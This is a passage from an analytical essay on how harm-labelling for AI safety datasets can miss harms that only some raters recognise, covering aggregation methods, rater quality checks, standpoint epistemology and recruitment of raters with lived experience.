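Kohli ran the method on real judgements of whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. In the smaller of two datasets, 123 people had rated nearly all of the same 350 conversations. These raters often disagreed, but the method labelled 98 per cent of the conversations with more than 99 per cent confidence. For conversations it classified as safe, it estimated that raters said "safe" only 50 to 61 per cent of the time, and it treated the other answers as errors. Kohli regards this as mistaking legitimate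 disagreement for incompetence.

However, Kohli measured success by closeness to the raw distribution of ratings, so a method that looks for one true answer was bound to do badly. The raters also differed from the firm's. In the larger dataset, a majority called most conversations unsafe, so dissenters there usually saw less harm than other raters did.

### Asking raters what others will say

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) devised a method that can overrule the majority without knowing in advance who the experts are. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes. The method asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. People who say yes expect nearly everyone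 to agree, and even those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method picks it.

In the pool with 10 per cent concept-holders, suppose the concept-holders predict that 15 per cent of raters will flag the dinner invitation, since they know that few people see the problem. Everyone else predicts 10 per cent. The average prediction is

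0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 10% = 10.5%

The actual figure is 18 per cent, so "harmful" is surprisingly popular and the method picks it. This lets a tenth of the pool override the other nine tenths, which could never happen under a majority vote.

The method still takes many labels. With five raters, a single flag is 20 per cent of the vote, which already exceeds the prediction. The method would therefore classify the invitation as harmful 63 per cent of the time, but it would also classify an ordinary remark as harmful 41 per cent of the time. Even with a large panel, an ordinary remark gets about as many flags as people predict, so whether it exceeds the prediction is a matter of chance. The firm would have to require a clear margin above the prediction, and measuring that margin takes roughly as many labels as the test of 18 against 10 per cent.

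The result also depends on most raters being unaware of the concept. If they predicted that 19 per cent would flag the invitation, the average prediction would be 18.6 per cent and the method would label it harmless. People might well make that prediction if they had heard of sexual harassment but considered it an invention of oversensitive colleagues. Surprisingly popular voting is therefore better suited to concepts most raters have never heard of than to those they refuse, in Pohlhaus's sense.

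The method also can't tell insight from eccentricity. If the raters who object to food know that few people agree with them, they too will predict about 15 per cent, and the method will label remarks about lunch harmful. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the method assumes people report their answers and predictions honestly, without trying to influence the result, which raters may not do if their pay depends on their answers.

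### Choosing whose labels count

In 2022 and 2023, researchers tried to stop majorities from overruling minorities by predicting how individual raters would respond. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. A designer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws raters who fit the description and predicts their labels, repeats this many times, and takes a middle value as the verdict.

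Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries of raters for a toxicity classifier. They gave non-white raters 2.9 times as many seats as the dataset would have given them by default, and non-binary raters 31.5 times as many. This changed 14 per cent of the classifications, so the choice of jury makes a practical difference, but the experiment does not show that the new classifications were better.

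A designer can also name individual jurors. If the firm knew which raters had the concept, it could fill all 12 seats with them, and they would nearly always flag the dinner invitation. If it knew only the raters' demographic groups and drew a jury of 12 from a group in which 30 per cent have the concept, a majority would vote "harmful" only about 7 per cent of the time. Taking the median verdict of many such juries would make that outcome rarer still. If no rater in the dataset had the concept, the designer would have no suitable jurors to choose.

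In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a system that does not need a designer to choose the jury. One part predicts which group a text might harm, and another predicts how offensive members of that group would find it. On a five-point scale, the average error in predicting the group members' mean rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The system could alert a moderator when the people a post targets probably disagree with the majority.

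It would be less useful for the dinner invitation, which doesn't mention women or any other group. In a check of 100 texts, the system correctly identified the full list of targeted groups for 58. It also has less data to learn from where it matters most, because raters tend to include few members of targeted groups. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such predictions are no substitute for including those groups in data collection.

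*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tests whether changing the training method can make up for what majority labels discard. It uses HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Raters disagreed about nearly half of the posts. For 405 of 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

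Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on majority labels, another on the proportions of raters who chose each label, and a third with a separate component for each of 106 raters. All three classified at least 80 per cent of the undisputed posts correctly, but their accuracy on the disputed posts was 58, 58 and 55 per cent. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that designers need to change how they collect labels, for instance by replacing the three categories with a graded scale of harm.

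The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than they suggest. The accuracy figures appear to compare each prediction with the majority label. If so, a model that had learned to side with a perceptive minority would score lower for doing so. The third model also averaged its predictions for the separate raters, which, as Muhumuza and colleagues point out, can hide the minority's view again.

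The disputes in HateXplain may not involve missing concepts. Raters also highlighted the words that led them to their answers, and in 58 per cent of the pairs who disagreed about hate and offence, more than half of the highlighted words were the same. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They seem to have noticed the same thing but classified it differently, though noise is hard to rule out with three raters per post. If the raters did lack a concept, the harm they missed would more likely be among the posts that all three called "normal", which count as agreement in the study.

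### Quality checks that remove concept-holders

All these methods need the dataset to include the concept-holders' labels. But designers often check raters' work before analysing it, and some of these checks could remove those labels.

One common check measures how often each rater agrees with the others. In the batch of 300 remarks, raters without the concept agree with the majority on 270, or 90 per cent. The concept-holder agrees on only 190, or 63 per cent. A firm that drops anyone below 80 per cent would drop her. Average agreement would then rise, which the firm might take as proof that she was a bad rater. On the original 1,000 remarks, where only 40 are harassing, she would agree on 87 per cent and pass the check. The check therefore does the most damage in a dataset that concentrates on subtle harms.

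In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on annotation and criticise designers for treating raters as noisy sensors whose differences need to be removed. Removing a dissenter raises agreement scores whether or not she is right. The paper's claim that high scores require designers to eliminate divergent raters or labels is too strong, because clearer instructions and correcting real mistakes also raise agreement.

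Reference labels can have a similar effect. Suppose applicants must label 20 remarks and match the reference label on at least 15 to pass. Five of the remarks are harassing, but the test's designers lack the concept and have marked them "not hostile". Raters without the concept match each reference label with probability 0.9, so 99 per cent of them pass. Concept-holders do equally well on the other 15 remarks but usually contradict the reference label on these five, so only 37 per cent pass. The share of concept-holders falls from 10 per cent of applicants to 4 per cent of the pool. The firm would then need about 750 labels on a single remark to detect this minority, instead of 130.

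If the designers had the concept and marked the five remarks "hostile", the same test would help to find raters who also had it and raise their share to 23 per cent.

The answer key can also determine how much a rater's labels count. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled video clips, used reference labels to set each rater's starting error rates in the Dawid–Skene method, and treated its in-house experts as reliable from the start. This is reasonable for deciding whether a dog is barking in a clip. If a team labelled harmful remarks this way and its experts lacked a concept needed to recognise the harm, the method would start by treating raters who had the concept as unreliable.

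A small student project suggests how this can happen even when a designer wants to include more people. For his bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Unheard and Misunderstood*, Yotkov (2025) designed an annotation tool for people with ADHD, explicitly to reduce hermeneutical injustice. Seven people who reported having ADHD labelled answers to everyday questions as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful. Yotkov counted differences from his own labels as "mislabelling". The average rate was 43 per cent, and only one person stayed below the limit of 30 per cent, so an entrance test with that limit would have excluded the other six.

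The participants may simply have made mistakes, since they had five minutes and most felt rushed. But one was unsure whether a "helpful" answer had to be correct or only had to sound helpful, and people could reasonably disagree about that. The study had no comparison group without ADHD, and Yotkov acknowledges that his own labels may have biased the result. Participants also judged helpfulness, not harm, so the thesis doesn't show that people with ADHD have concepts that other raters lack. It does show that scoring against an answer key counts any disagreement with the designer as an error.

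Raters who know about such checks may adapt to them. Munir and colleagues describe workers in the Global South who fear losing pay and so give the answers they think the client wants instead of the ones they believe. If the firm's raters who have the concept did this, they would flag harassing remarks no more often than anyone else. The share of flags would fall from 18 to 10 per cent, and the labels would look as if nobody in the pool had the concept.

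## Do people who suffer a harm understand it better?

The methods for finding perceptive raters in a pool fail if the pool contains none. An obvious place to look for them is among people who suffer the harm. Standpoint epistemology, a school of thought with roots in Marxism and feminism, gives reasons to expect these people to understand the harm better. But those reasons apply much less well when the designer knows only a rater's demographic group.

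Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, gives the example of a planner without disabilities whom a city hires to make a block accessible to disabled people. The planner is officially the expert, but a disabled resident may well know more about what needs changing. Toole divides the theory into three claims:

- What people know depends on their social position.
- Some disadvantaged positions give people an advantage on some questions.
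- People have to work for a standpoint, meaning a critical understanding of how power operates. It doesn't come with the position.

Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, or accept both and still doubt that shared reflection adds very much.

### Social position affects what people know

Nancy Hartsock, one of the founders of feminist standpoint theory, wrote that material life "not only structures but sets limits on the understanding of social relations" (quoted in Tilton 2024, *That's Above My Paygrade*). On this view, people learn from what happens to them, and different things happen to people in different positions. For example, a man may sincerely report that there is no sexism in his philosophy department because his colleagues make sexist remarks to women only when he is not around.

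This claim applies to everyone. For example, city dwellers learn to dart through crowds, and nobody thinks they are oppressed (Tilton borrows this example from the philosopher Quill Kukla). The claim implies that raters from different groups will label some items differently, mostly items close to their own experience. It doesn't establish whose knowledge is better, which group will flag more of these items, or which will be right, so it is compatible with both missed harm and amplified harm.

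### Why a disadvantage might help

Toole says that a person has an epistemic advantage on a question when she has more evidence about it or handles the evidence more competently. Toole illustrates this with a case from the philosophy of disagreement. Two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If both have read the bill and are equally good at arithmetic, neither has a reason to trust her own answer more. But if one of them guessed without looking at the bill, the other has better evidence, and if one has drunk too much wine, the other is reasoning better.

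Oppressed people often have more evidence about oppression because they experience it. Patricia Hill Collins writes about "controlling images", stereotypes such as the mammy and the welfare recipient that help to justify Black women's low social position. Tilton points out that these images conflict with what Black women know about themselves and one another, which gives them evidence that the usual account is false. They also have a stronger motive to look for a better account.

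Toole adds that people with little power have to anticipate how the powerful will see things, while the powerful rarely need to do the same for them. Vanello (2025) recounts in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* that Carmita Wood started taking the stairs after the professor cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She had to plan her movements around the professor, who presumably had no such need.

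In *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, Wu (2022) simulated groups that learn from one another, without assuming that anyone has special experiences. The dominant group ignored or discounted the marginalised group's testimony, and the marginalised group ended up with several epistemic advantages. A group that listens to everybody has more information than a group that listens mainly to itself. This suggests that part of the advantage could come from listening rather than from suffering.

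None of these arguments shows that every oppressed person knows better. Some accept the ideas that justify their treatment, and others have reasons not to examine that treatment too closely. The advantage is also limited to certain questions, and Tilton agrees with the philosopher Alison Wylie that only investigation can show which ones. A rater who ticks "woman" is more likely than a man to have experienced sexism, but that is no reason to expect her to be good at recognising contempt for disabled people. Her answer also doesn't show whether she has had the experience that an item describes.

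### Is it the oppression or the experience?

Lidal Dror argued in 2023 that any such advantage comes from the greater relevant experience and stronger motives that oppressed people tend to have, rather than from oppression itself. Dror defends this view with a thought experiment, which Vanello summarises. Jane, a white expert on the Black civil rights movement, knows every fact about the oppression of Black people in the United States, including the moral facts. She can't know how it feels to be a Black woman facing discrimination, but Dror finds it implausible that she therefore understands less about how racism operates.

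Dror's reason is that the wrongness of oppression lies largely in how people are treated, for example unequally, and others can learn about this treatment without experiencing it themselves. Dror makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on what the experience is like. On this view, privileged people are often to blame for their ignorance, since nothing in principle stops them from learning.

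Toole, by contrast, thinks only marginalised people can have the advantage. But she defines it by evidence and competence alone, and she accepts that other people can get evidence of oppression from testimony or observation. By that definition Jane could have the advantage too, so Dror seems to be right on this point.

Vanello offers the best reply to Dror. Someone who has suffered a serious wrong must rebuild her sense of who she is to include what happened to her. Vanello argues that the pain of doing this is part of what makes the act wrong. If so, Jane is missing an aspect of the wrong itself and not just a feeling. Vanello thinks this explains why a historian's account of the Holocaust cannot replace a survivor's testimony, however much the historian knows. He does not conclude that victims understand the wrong better overall.

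The pain may well be part of the wrong, but Jane can learn about it by listening to survivors, and Vanello accepts that listeners gain some understanding this way. Jane can't provide that testimony herself. In the thought experiment she has all the facts, but somebody had to discover them first. If nobody had yet formed the concept of sexual harassment in 1973, she could not have learned it by reading. First-hand experience is therefore likely to matter most while people are still forming a concept. Once they have formed it, as Vanello notes, others can learn it and use it to identify new cases.

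If Dror is right, a designer should choose raters for what they have experienced and learned, and use group membership only as a clue to that. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, makes the related point that social location can stand in for sources of advantage that we can't observe. Asking about group membership is therefore better than nothing when a designer can't ask about anything else. Vanello's reply suggests that victims may be able to add something about how serious a harm is, even where other raters can recognise it.

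### A standpoint takes work

Wylie describes a standpoint as something people struggle for, by becoming critically aware of how their position affects what they and others know. Sandra Harding's example of a question that starts this process is whether it is really nature, and not culture, that gives women a second day's work at home after their paid one. A woman could work both shifts for years without asking this. A man could also ask it, and Harding explicitly holds that men can achieve a feminist standpoint.

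Toole compares consciousness-raising, which Lin Farley's group practised, to professional training. A patient with a racing heart and a flushed face may think she is having panic attacks, while a doctor infers high blood pressure from the same symptoms. Training has given the doctor more concepts, which help her notice further evidence, and more skill in drawing conclusions from it.

Toole gives colorism, or prejudice in favour of lighter skin, as one example of a concept that works like this. People who have the concept notice that light-skinned Black actresses get more roles and magazine covers than dark-skinned ones. Others may notice only that a Black actress is on the cover. Like Falbo, Toole thinks people can have a concept and still fail to apply it, and she expects consciousness-raising to help with that too.

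Paciscopi's *Epistemic Injustice and Standpoint Theory* summarises earlier work in which Toole separates concepts people share only within their own community from concepts they also share with outsiders. Marginalised people who have achieved a standpoint tend to have both kinds, since they also know the dominant group's concepts. Members of the dominant group usually have only the second kind.

The comparison with medicine has a weakness. Doctors can check each other's diagnoses and see whether treatment works. It is harder to tell whether people who meet to compare experiences have discovered a pattern or only convinced themselves that one exists. Toole calls consciousness-raising both necessary and sufficient for the better knowledge that a standpoint provides. That claim is true by definition if a meeting counts as consciousness-raising only when it removes distortions, but very probably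 false if every sincere meeting counts.

Toole leaves open how to tell who has achieved a standpoint, though she considers the Combahee River Collective a clear case. This group of Black lesbian feminists, active from about 1974 to 1980, criticised both the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black Nationalist movement.

The best reply on Toole's behalf is that outsiders can often test what such a group claims, even if they can't certify the group. For example, anyone can count magazine covers, though it may not have occurred to them to do so before somebody told them about colorism.

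If the third claim is right, a demographic checkbox does not record what matters most. Suppose 60 of 100 people who tick a box have had a certain experience, and 40 per cent of those 60 have worked out what was wrong with it. Then 24 of the 100 have the concept, and the other 76 may label the item much as anybody else would.

### Can people without the experience learn to see it?

Tilton thinks that some privileged people have turned standpoint theory into an excuse. In *Down Girl*, a book about misogyny, the philosopher Kate Manne concentrated on straight white women and explained that, given her own privileged position, she would inevitably make a mess of anything wider. Tilton reconstructs the reasoning behind such remarks:

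1. Only people in a marginalised position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face strong limits on what they can know about important matters.
3. So privileged people face strong limits on what they can know about oppression that they do not suffer.

The first premise has some support in the literature. Collins writes that Black women's shared "angle of vision" is unavailable to others, although in the same book she rejects as separatist the idea that only Black women can produce Black feminist thought. Tilton rejects the premise, and her best evidence is the example of two white feminists.

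Susan Brownmiller, whose memoir is a source for Wood's story, argued in 1975 that rape was a means of controlling women and not just random violence. But Angela Davis later pointed out that Brownmiller also drew on the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. Gerda Lerner had criticised that myth in 1972, along with the related myth of the "bad" Black woman. Brownmiller's social position may help to explain her mistake, but it didn't make it inevitable. Lerner also wrote that Black women had seen the connection between the two myths very clearly, so her example shows that outsiders can learn to understand a harm, though they may not be the first to understand it.

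Mariana Ortega raises a more troubling objection. She describes white feminists who read and cite women of colour and sincerely want to understand them, but still get them wrong. They are worse placed than people who know they are ignorant, because they feel sure of themselves. Ortega thinks escaping this state requires long and demanding involvement in other people's lives.

Tilton replies that standpoints come in degrees, and that people who do some of the work usually understand more than people who do none. She also recommends talking to members of the group, because people who only read can't check their ideas with them. These points answer the claim that outsiders can't learn, but not the worry that they will overestimate what they have learned. Tilton also leaves open whether privileged people sometimes have moral reasons to keep quiet, for instance when scholars build careers on writing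 about the oppression that keeps others out of universities.

If Tilton is right, out-group raters can learn the concepts they need to recognise a harm, and a company can't excuse gaps in its dataset by saying that nobody on the team had suffered that harm.

### Who gets into the room

Even people who accept all three claims can apply them badly. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò describes a journalist who had dropped a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black, and who offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he is a professor who did not grow up in the kind of poor, redlined neighbourhood she had in mind, so he lacked the relevant experience too. He writes that if he had grown up in one, they probably would not have been talking on the phone.

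Táíwò explains this as a chain of selection. In 1965, American immigration law began to favour skilled workers, which helped his parents immigrate from Nigeria. Their education and income helped him get into advanced classes at school, and those classes helped him get into university. At each step, the people who got through became less typical of those they might later have to speak for. As a result, a group's most advantaged members come to control its agenda, which Táíwò calls "elite capture".

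He also doubts that suffering teaches people much. He grants that it can when people work through it together, but he would bet that it more often damages them. He acknowledges that this is a conviction, not a finding.

Táíwò would prefer people to build "new rooms", and his example is the response to polluted water in Flint. When officials dismissed their complaints, residents handed out sampling kits and worked with scientists whose laboratories could prove that the state's reassuring report was fraudulent. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch to the polluted river was African American, like many of the residents, but that did not protect them. A laboratory could settle the residents' claim about the water, but it cannot test whether a remark is demeaning, so Flint is a better model for combining experience with expertise than for deciding disputed labels.

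Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that philosophers who are not marginalised should defer to marginalised people's moral testimony about their experiences, and that they can properly address some moral questions only through continuing discussion with such people, starting from trust. This demands more than handing over a file of notes, and it avoids some of what Táíwò objects to. Táíwò concedes that the person others defer to may well know more than anyone else present. But continuing discussion still leaves out people who cannot take part in it.

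Like the rooms Táíwò describes, a rater pool admits only some people. Joining may require an internet connection, fluent English and a passing score on a screening test. A rater who identifies as a member of the harmed group may therefore be as removed from the harm as Táíwò was from the neighbourhood in Helen's story.

### When people do not call it rape

People can suffer a harm without understanding it. Many rape survivors, for example, do not recognise what happened to them. Psychologists speak of "unacknowledged rape" when someone's experience meets a definition of rape but they do not call it that. Mary Koss studied women in this position in the 1980s. Wilson and Miller (2016), in *Meta-analysis of the prevalence of unacknowledged rape*, concluded that more than half of female survivors do not acknowledge that they were raped.

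Wilson and Miller analysed 28 studies of 5,917 women who had been raped since the age of 14 and found that, on average, 60.4 per cent did not acknowledge the rape. Many survivors use milder labels such as "bad sex" or "miscommunication". The rate varies considerably, and *It Happened to a Friend of Mine* gives a range of 30 to 88 per cent for sexual assault in general.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that insight comes automatically with experience, and they are roughly what the third claim predicts. But they don't show that the women lacked a concept. Nearly everyone knows the word "rape", but some women may understand it too narrowly, for instance if they believe the myths that Katharine Jenkins describes. Others may understand it well and not want to apply it to themselves.

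Women might not call an assault "rape" for several reasons. *Sexual femicide, non-sexual femicide and rape* treats milder labels as a way of coping, mostly soon after the event. Stigma, self-blame and fear of reprisal keep women from reporting assaults, and could also affect what they tell a researcher. According to *Nonconsensual Sexual Experience Acknowledgment*, people differ in what they mean by words like "rape" and "victim", and many prefer not to label themselves. A survey that records only whether a woman uses the word can't show which of these reasons applies.

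People who suffer a harm sometimes have a different threshold for it. *A Latent Class Analysis of Reproductive Coercion Experiences* describes interviews with women who had used a shelter for victims of domestic violence. They could say which behaviour was violent and intolerable, but they tolerated more of it from a partner. In signal detection terms, they seem to have been able to recognise violence but to have set a higher criterion for a partner's behaviour.

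Researchers could test for a missing concept by describing the same events to a woman as if they had happened to a stranger. If she calls the stranger's experience rape, but not her own, she has the concept. If she calls neither rape, her concept may be too narrow, or she may disagree with the researchers' definition. Waiting to see whether she later calls her own experience rape would tell us less. *Sexual Violence against Women in Germany* notes that acknowledgement develops gradually, but this could happen because people learn more about rape or because they no longer need to protect themselves from the thought.

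People seem to suffer whether or not they label the harm. *It Happened to a Friend of Mine* reports that women who do not acknowledge an assault have the same kinds of psychological and physical problems as those who do, and have them for longer, often because they do not seek help. *Mental health of victims of sexual violence in eastern Congo* reviews studies with conflicting results on whether acknowledging the assault helps. In some, women who used the word "rape" had fewer psychological problems and recovered faster, but in one they had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Women with worse symptoms may have more reason to look for an explanation, so distress could lead them to use the label.

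Unacknowledged rape also raises a difficulty for standpoint theory. If a theorist credits women who say "rape" with insight and says the others have not yet achieved a standpoint, no answer the women give could count against the theory. The difficulty is smaller here because the women themselves report the force or the lack of consent, and disagree with the researchers only about what to call the events. A woman who describes being held down after saying no is probably wrong if she says it wasn't rape, though she may have good reasons for avoiding the word. But the figures cover only survivors. To find out whether survivors recognise rape better or worse than other people, researchers would have to ask both groups about the same cases.

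Wilson and Miller advise researchers to ask about specific behaviour instead of using the word "rape", and a designer who wants raters with first-hand experience could do the same. If the average holds, the question "Have you ever been raped?" would miss about six in ten of the women it was meant to find. The ToxiREX team asked its raters whether they had been targets of toxic language, and some who answered "None" may have received messages that they would not call toxic. A question about behaviour would find more of them, but it would not show how they would label a similar message sent to someone else. Some might be unusually quick to recognise the harm, and others might resist calling it harm because of what that would imply about their own past.

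## Does recruiting different raters close the gap?

If the raters in a pool lack a concept, the designer can recruit people who have it. This works only if such people exist and the designer counts their labels. Whether she should count them depends on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes of annotation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot with a reward model. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

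### What are the labels for?

On the extension model, a good rater gives the answer the designers would give, and the designers can overrule her whenever they disagree. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Its developers at OpenAI wrote in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

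If raters must match the designers' judgements, the labels will have any gap the designers have, whoever does the labelling. The InstructGPT raters came from many countries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's survey of them, in which 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. But an entry test that rewards agreement with the designers tends to remove people who see things the designers don't. If the imaginary firm of 1973 hired Carmita Wood on these terms, her job would be to guess what the managers thought of the dinner invitation, and "not hostile" would count as the correct label.

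Coyne makes an exception for designers who want the labels to reflect what is really harmful, and not just their present opinion of it. These designers should choose raters who can recognise the harm. Most designers would probably say they want this, which makes it hard to justify testing raters against the designers' own labels.

On the evidence model, the choice of raters depends on what they are giving evidence about. A designer who wants to know what a community considers offensive needs a sample of that community, as in an opinion poll. In 1973 such a poll might have correctly found that nine in ten people saw nothing wrong with the dinner invitation. But to find out whether the invitation harms the woman who receives it, the designer needs people with relevant knowledge. Coyne relies here on the claim from standpoint epistemology that people in the affected position can often anticipate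 harms that outsiders can't. The pool of raters should be diverse enough to cover many kinds of harm, but it need not match the proportions of the population.

On the authority model, raters are a sort of "mini-legislature". Their decision gives the developers a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if the developers think it is mistaken. To have this authority, the raters must be a random or representative sample of the population. If a tenth of the population has the concept of sexual harassment, a representative panel will nearly always rate the dinner invitation as acceptable, and the developers would have to accept that.

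Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives to jurors, whose verdicts deserve respect both because jurors are chosen at random and because they tend to get at the truth. Jurors also hear witnesses, which suggests a remedy. Someone who has the concept could explain the harm to a representative panel without voting. The public would still decide, but with an understanding of the harm.

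Coyne calls a project self-defeating if its parts work against each other, for example if the designers choose raters to capture many different harms and then average out their judgements. Suppose that the firm uses panels of three and a majority vote, and that concept-holders flag the dinner invitation 90 per cent of the time and other raters 10 per cent. A panel with no concept-holders flags it 3 per cent of the time, a panel with one 17 per cent, a panel with two 83 per cent and a panel with three 97 per cent. If the firm puts only one concept-holder on each panel, the other two raters will usually outvote them, so the firm is mostly paying for knowledge it doesn't use.

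Existing projects don't always fit one model. Coyne treats Jury Learning, in which a designer chooses the mix of raters whose predicted labels count, as a clear case of authority. But the moderators who tried it gave non-binary raters many times their default share of jury seats, so they weren't assembling a representative sample. They may have thought these raters knew more, which would make it a case of evidence.

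### Projects that recruited for knowledge

Several recent projects chose raters because they expected them to recognise a particular harm. For *TIDEs*, Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 3,479 posts from YouTube, Reddit, Tumblr and Truth Social for training software to detect transphobia. They hired four trans and nonbinary raters at $20 an hour, after meeting each one to check that they were familiar with transphobia online. The study's first author and one of the four labelled every post, and they met to settle disagreements.

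One post describes "males" as biologically incapable of love or empathy. It doesn't mention trans people, and an outsider might see only an insult to men. The raters labelled it transphobic because they knew that some anti-trans feminists call trans women "males". This was a reasonable guess, but nothing in the post shows whom the writer meant. Lameiro and colleagues argue that such claims about biology conflict with trans identity even if the writer meant cisgender men (men who are not trans), though they accept that some users wouldn't mind such posts.

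The raters also contributed to the definitions. The team began with a short codebook of common types of transphobia, such as calling trans people mentally ill, and asked the raters to add to it as they worked. This differs greatly from the extension model, although the first author took part in every decision.

A model trained on the labels classified 82 per cent of the test posts correctly, compared with 71 per cent for the better of Perspective's two scores. However, the same team had labelled the test posts, so the result mainly shows that software can learn this team's judgements and that Perspective had not learned them.

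In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) recruited raters through civil society organisations in Jordan, Francophone West Africa and Kenya. The raters checked 3,022 items in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili for online violence against women and girls. Two women labelled the items in each language, and a third, who had worked on gendered disinformation, settled disagreements. All were native speakers from the region and were members of the organisations or consultants to them.

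Before labelling began, the organisations ran tip lines where people could forward abuse they had seen, and chose the keywords that the team used to find more of it on X. ToxiREX instead used GPT-4o to select the conversations that raters would see. Local knowledge may matter as much at this stage as in labelling, because raters can't flag a kind of abuse they are never shown.

The best existing tool found 47 per cent of the abusive Swahili items in ALTO, and a model trained partly on ALTO found 82 per cent. But that model also flagged 75 per cent of the harmless Swahili items about women or other vulnerable gender or sexual identities, while a large safety model from OpenAI flagged 19 per cent. It also flagged a harmless French post that reclaimed "go facile", slang for a promiscuous woman. Software like this could silence women talking about their own lives, even though women had labelled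 the data correctly.

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, compared disabled people's judgements with those of AI models. They collected 200 social media comments and classed 175 as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. Nearly two thirds of these seemed unintentional, such as a remark that someone is brave for living with a disability. On a ten-point scale, 130 disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average toxicity of 7.07, while three commercial moderation tools gave them an average of 2.46.

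That difference is striking, but the numbers don't measure quite the same thing. A tool like Perspective estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic, while the raters said how toxic they found it. Chatbots from 2024 (GPT-4, Claude and Llama) made a different mistake by rating comments as more ableist than the disabled raters did, especially comments that weren't ableist. They had clearly learned the word "ableism" in training, but applied it too widely.

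These projects show that teams can recruit raters for what they know, and that existing tools often disagree with those raters. They are weaker evidence that the raters' identity made the difference. Neither the TIDEs team nor the ALTO team had a panel of outsiders label the same items under the same guidelines, so better-chosen posts, training in the local language or careful discussion could explain some of the improvement. Phutane and colleagues did collect ratings from 60 people without disabilities, but mainly to see whether AI models agreed with them more than with disabled people. They also found their ableist comments largely by searching for posts in which disabled people had already complained about ableism, so their dataset is unlikely to contain harms that disabled people themselves don't yet have a concept for.

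### Members of one group disagree

Recruits may know a great deal and still disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, insults that some members of the targeted group use to express pride or friendship. They recruited 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters and gave each 100 posts containing a slur their own community had reclaimed.

The raters agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, was no higher than 0.33 on any question for any of the three slurs. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether a moderation system should report a post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group. Chance and colleagues conclude that membership of a community is not enough to produce reliable labels.

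The conclusion is sound, but the study probably makes these communities look more divided than they are. Only six to nine people judged each slur, and they came from several countries, had no training, and saw the posts without context. Two raters gave opposite answers about a tweet saying that some women "want a lemonade moment so bad", because one thought it was about Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. They disagreed about the reference rather than about values, and a note explaining it might have resolved the disagreement.

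Agreement was higher in the projects with guidelines and discussion. The ALTO raters' agreement scores were 0.47 to 0.54 on the general type of violence. Before their meetings, the TIDEs raters disagreed on 543 of the 3,479 posts (16 per cent). The chance-corrected score would be about 0.68 if each rater called roughly 45 per cent of posts transphobic. But the tasks were different, and many of the TIDEs posts were easy to label because they had nothing to do with trans people. Shared instructions can also lead raters to give the same answer without persuading them that it is right.

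Coyne's distinctions help explain these disagreements. Whether a platform should report a post is partly a question of policy, and two Black raters can understand a use of the n-word the same way but want different policies, so low agreement on that question doesn't show that either lacks knowledge. But the raters also disagreed about whether the slurs were reclaimed (0.05 to 0.18), which is closer to a question of fact. Some said they couldn't imagine a reclaimed use of the word in the post, and others couldn't tell apart the two types of reclamation in the instructions. A designer who had hired only one of these raters could not have discovered any of this.

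### Finding the right people

Most recruitment begins with a question about identity, and the available answers are broad. One trans participant in the slur study said they had not reclaimed the anti-gay slur because they thought it was for cisgender gay men to reclaim. A form that asks about membership of the LGBTQIA+ community would still count this person as an in-group rater for that slur.

"Disabled" is an even broader category. Of the 170 disabled people in the study by Phutane and colleagues, 58 per cent reported psychological disorders, 38 per cent had impaired mobility, 32 per cent were blind or had low vision, and 15 per cent were deaf or hard of hearing. Many reported more than one disability. On average, six or seven disabled people rated the toxicity of each comment. If the survey assigned comments at random, about a third of the comments about deafness would have had no rater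 who was deaf or hard of hearing.

Designers can ask applicants narrower questions. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend recruiting by lived experience, although screening for experience did not change harm ratings in AXLE, a 2026 experiment. Lameiro and colleagues asked about familiarity with transphobia, which is closer to what matters, since a trans person may rarely use social media. But an interviewer needs some grasp of a concept to recognise that an applicant has it. Managers in 1973 could have interviewed every member of Lin Farley's group and concluded that the women were unusually sensitive.

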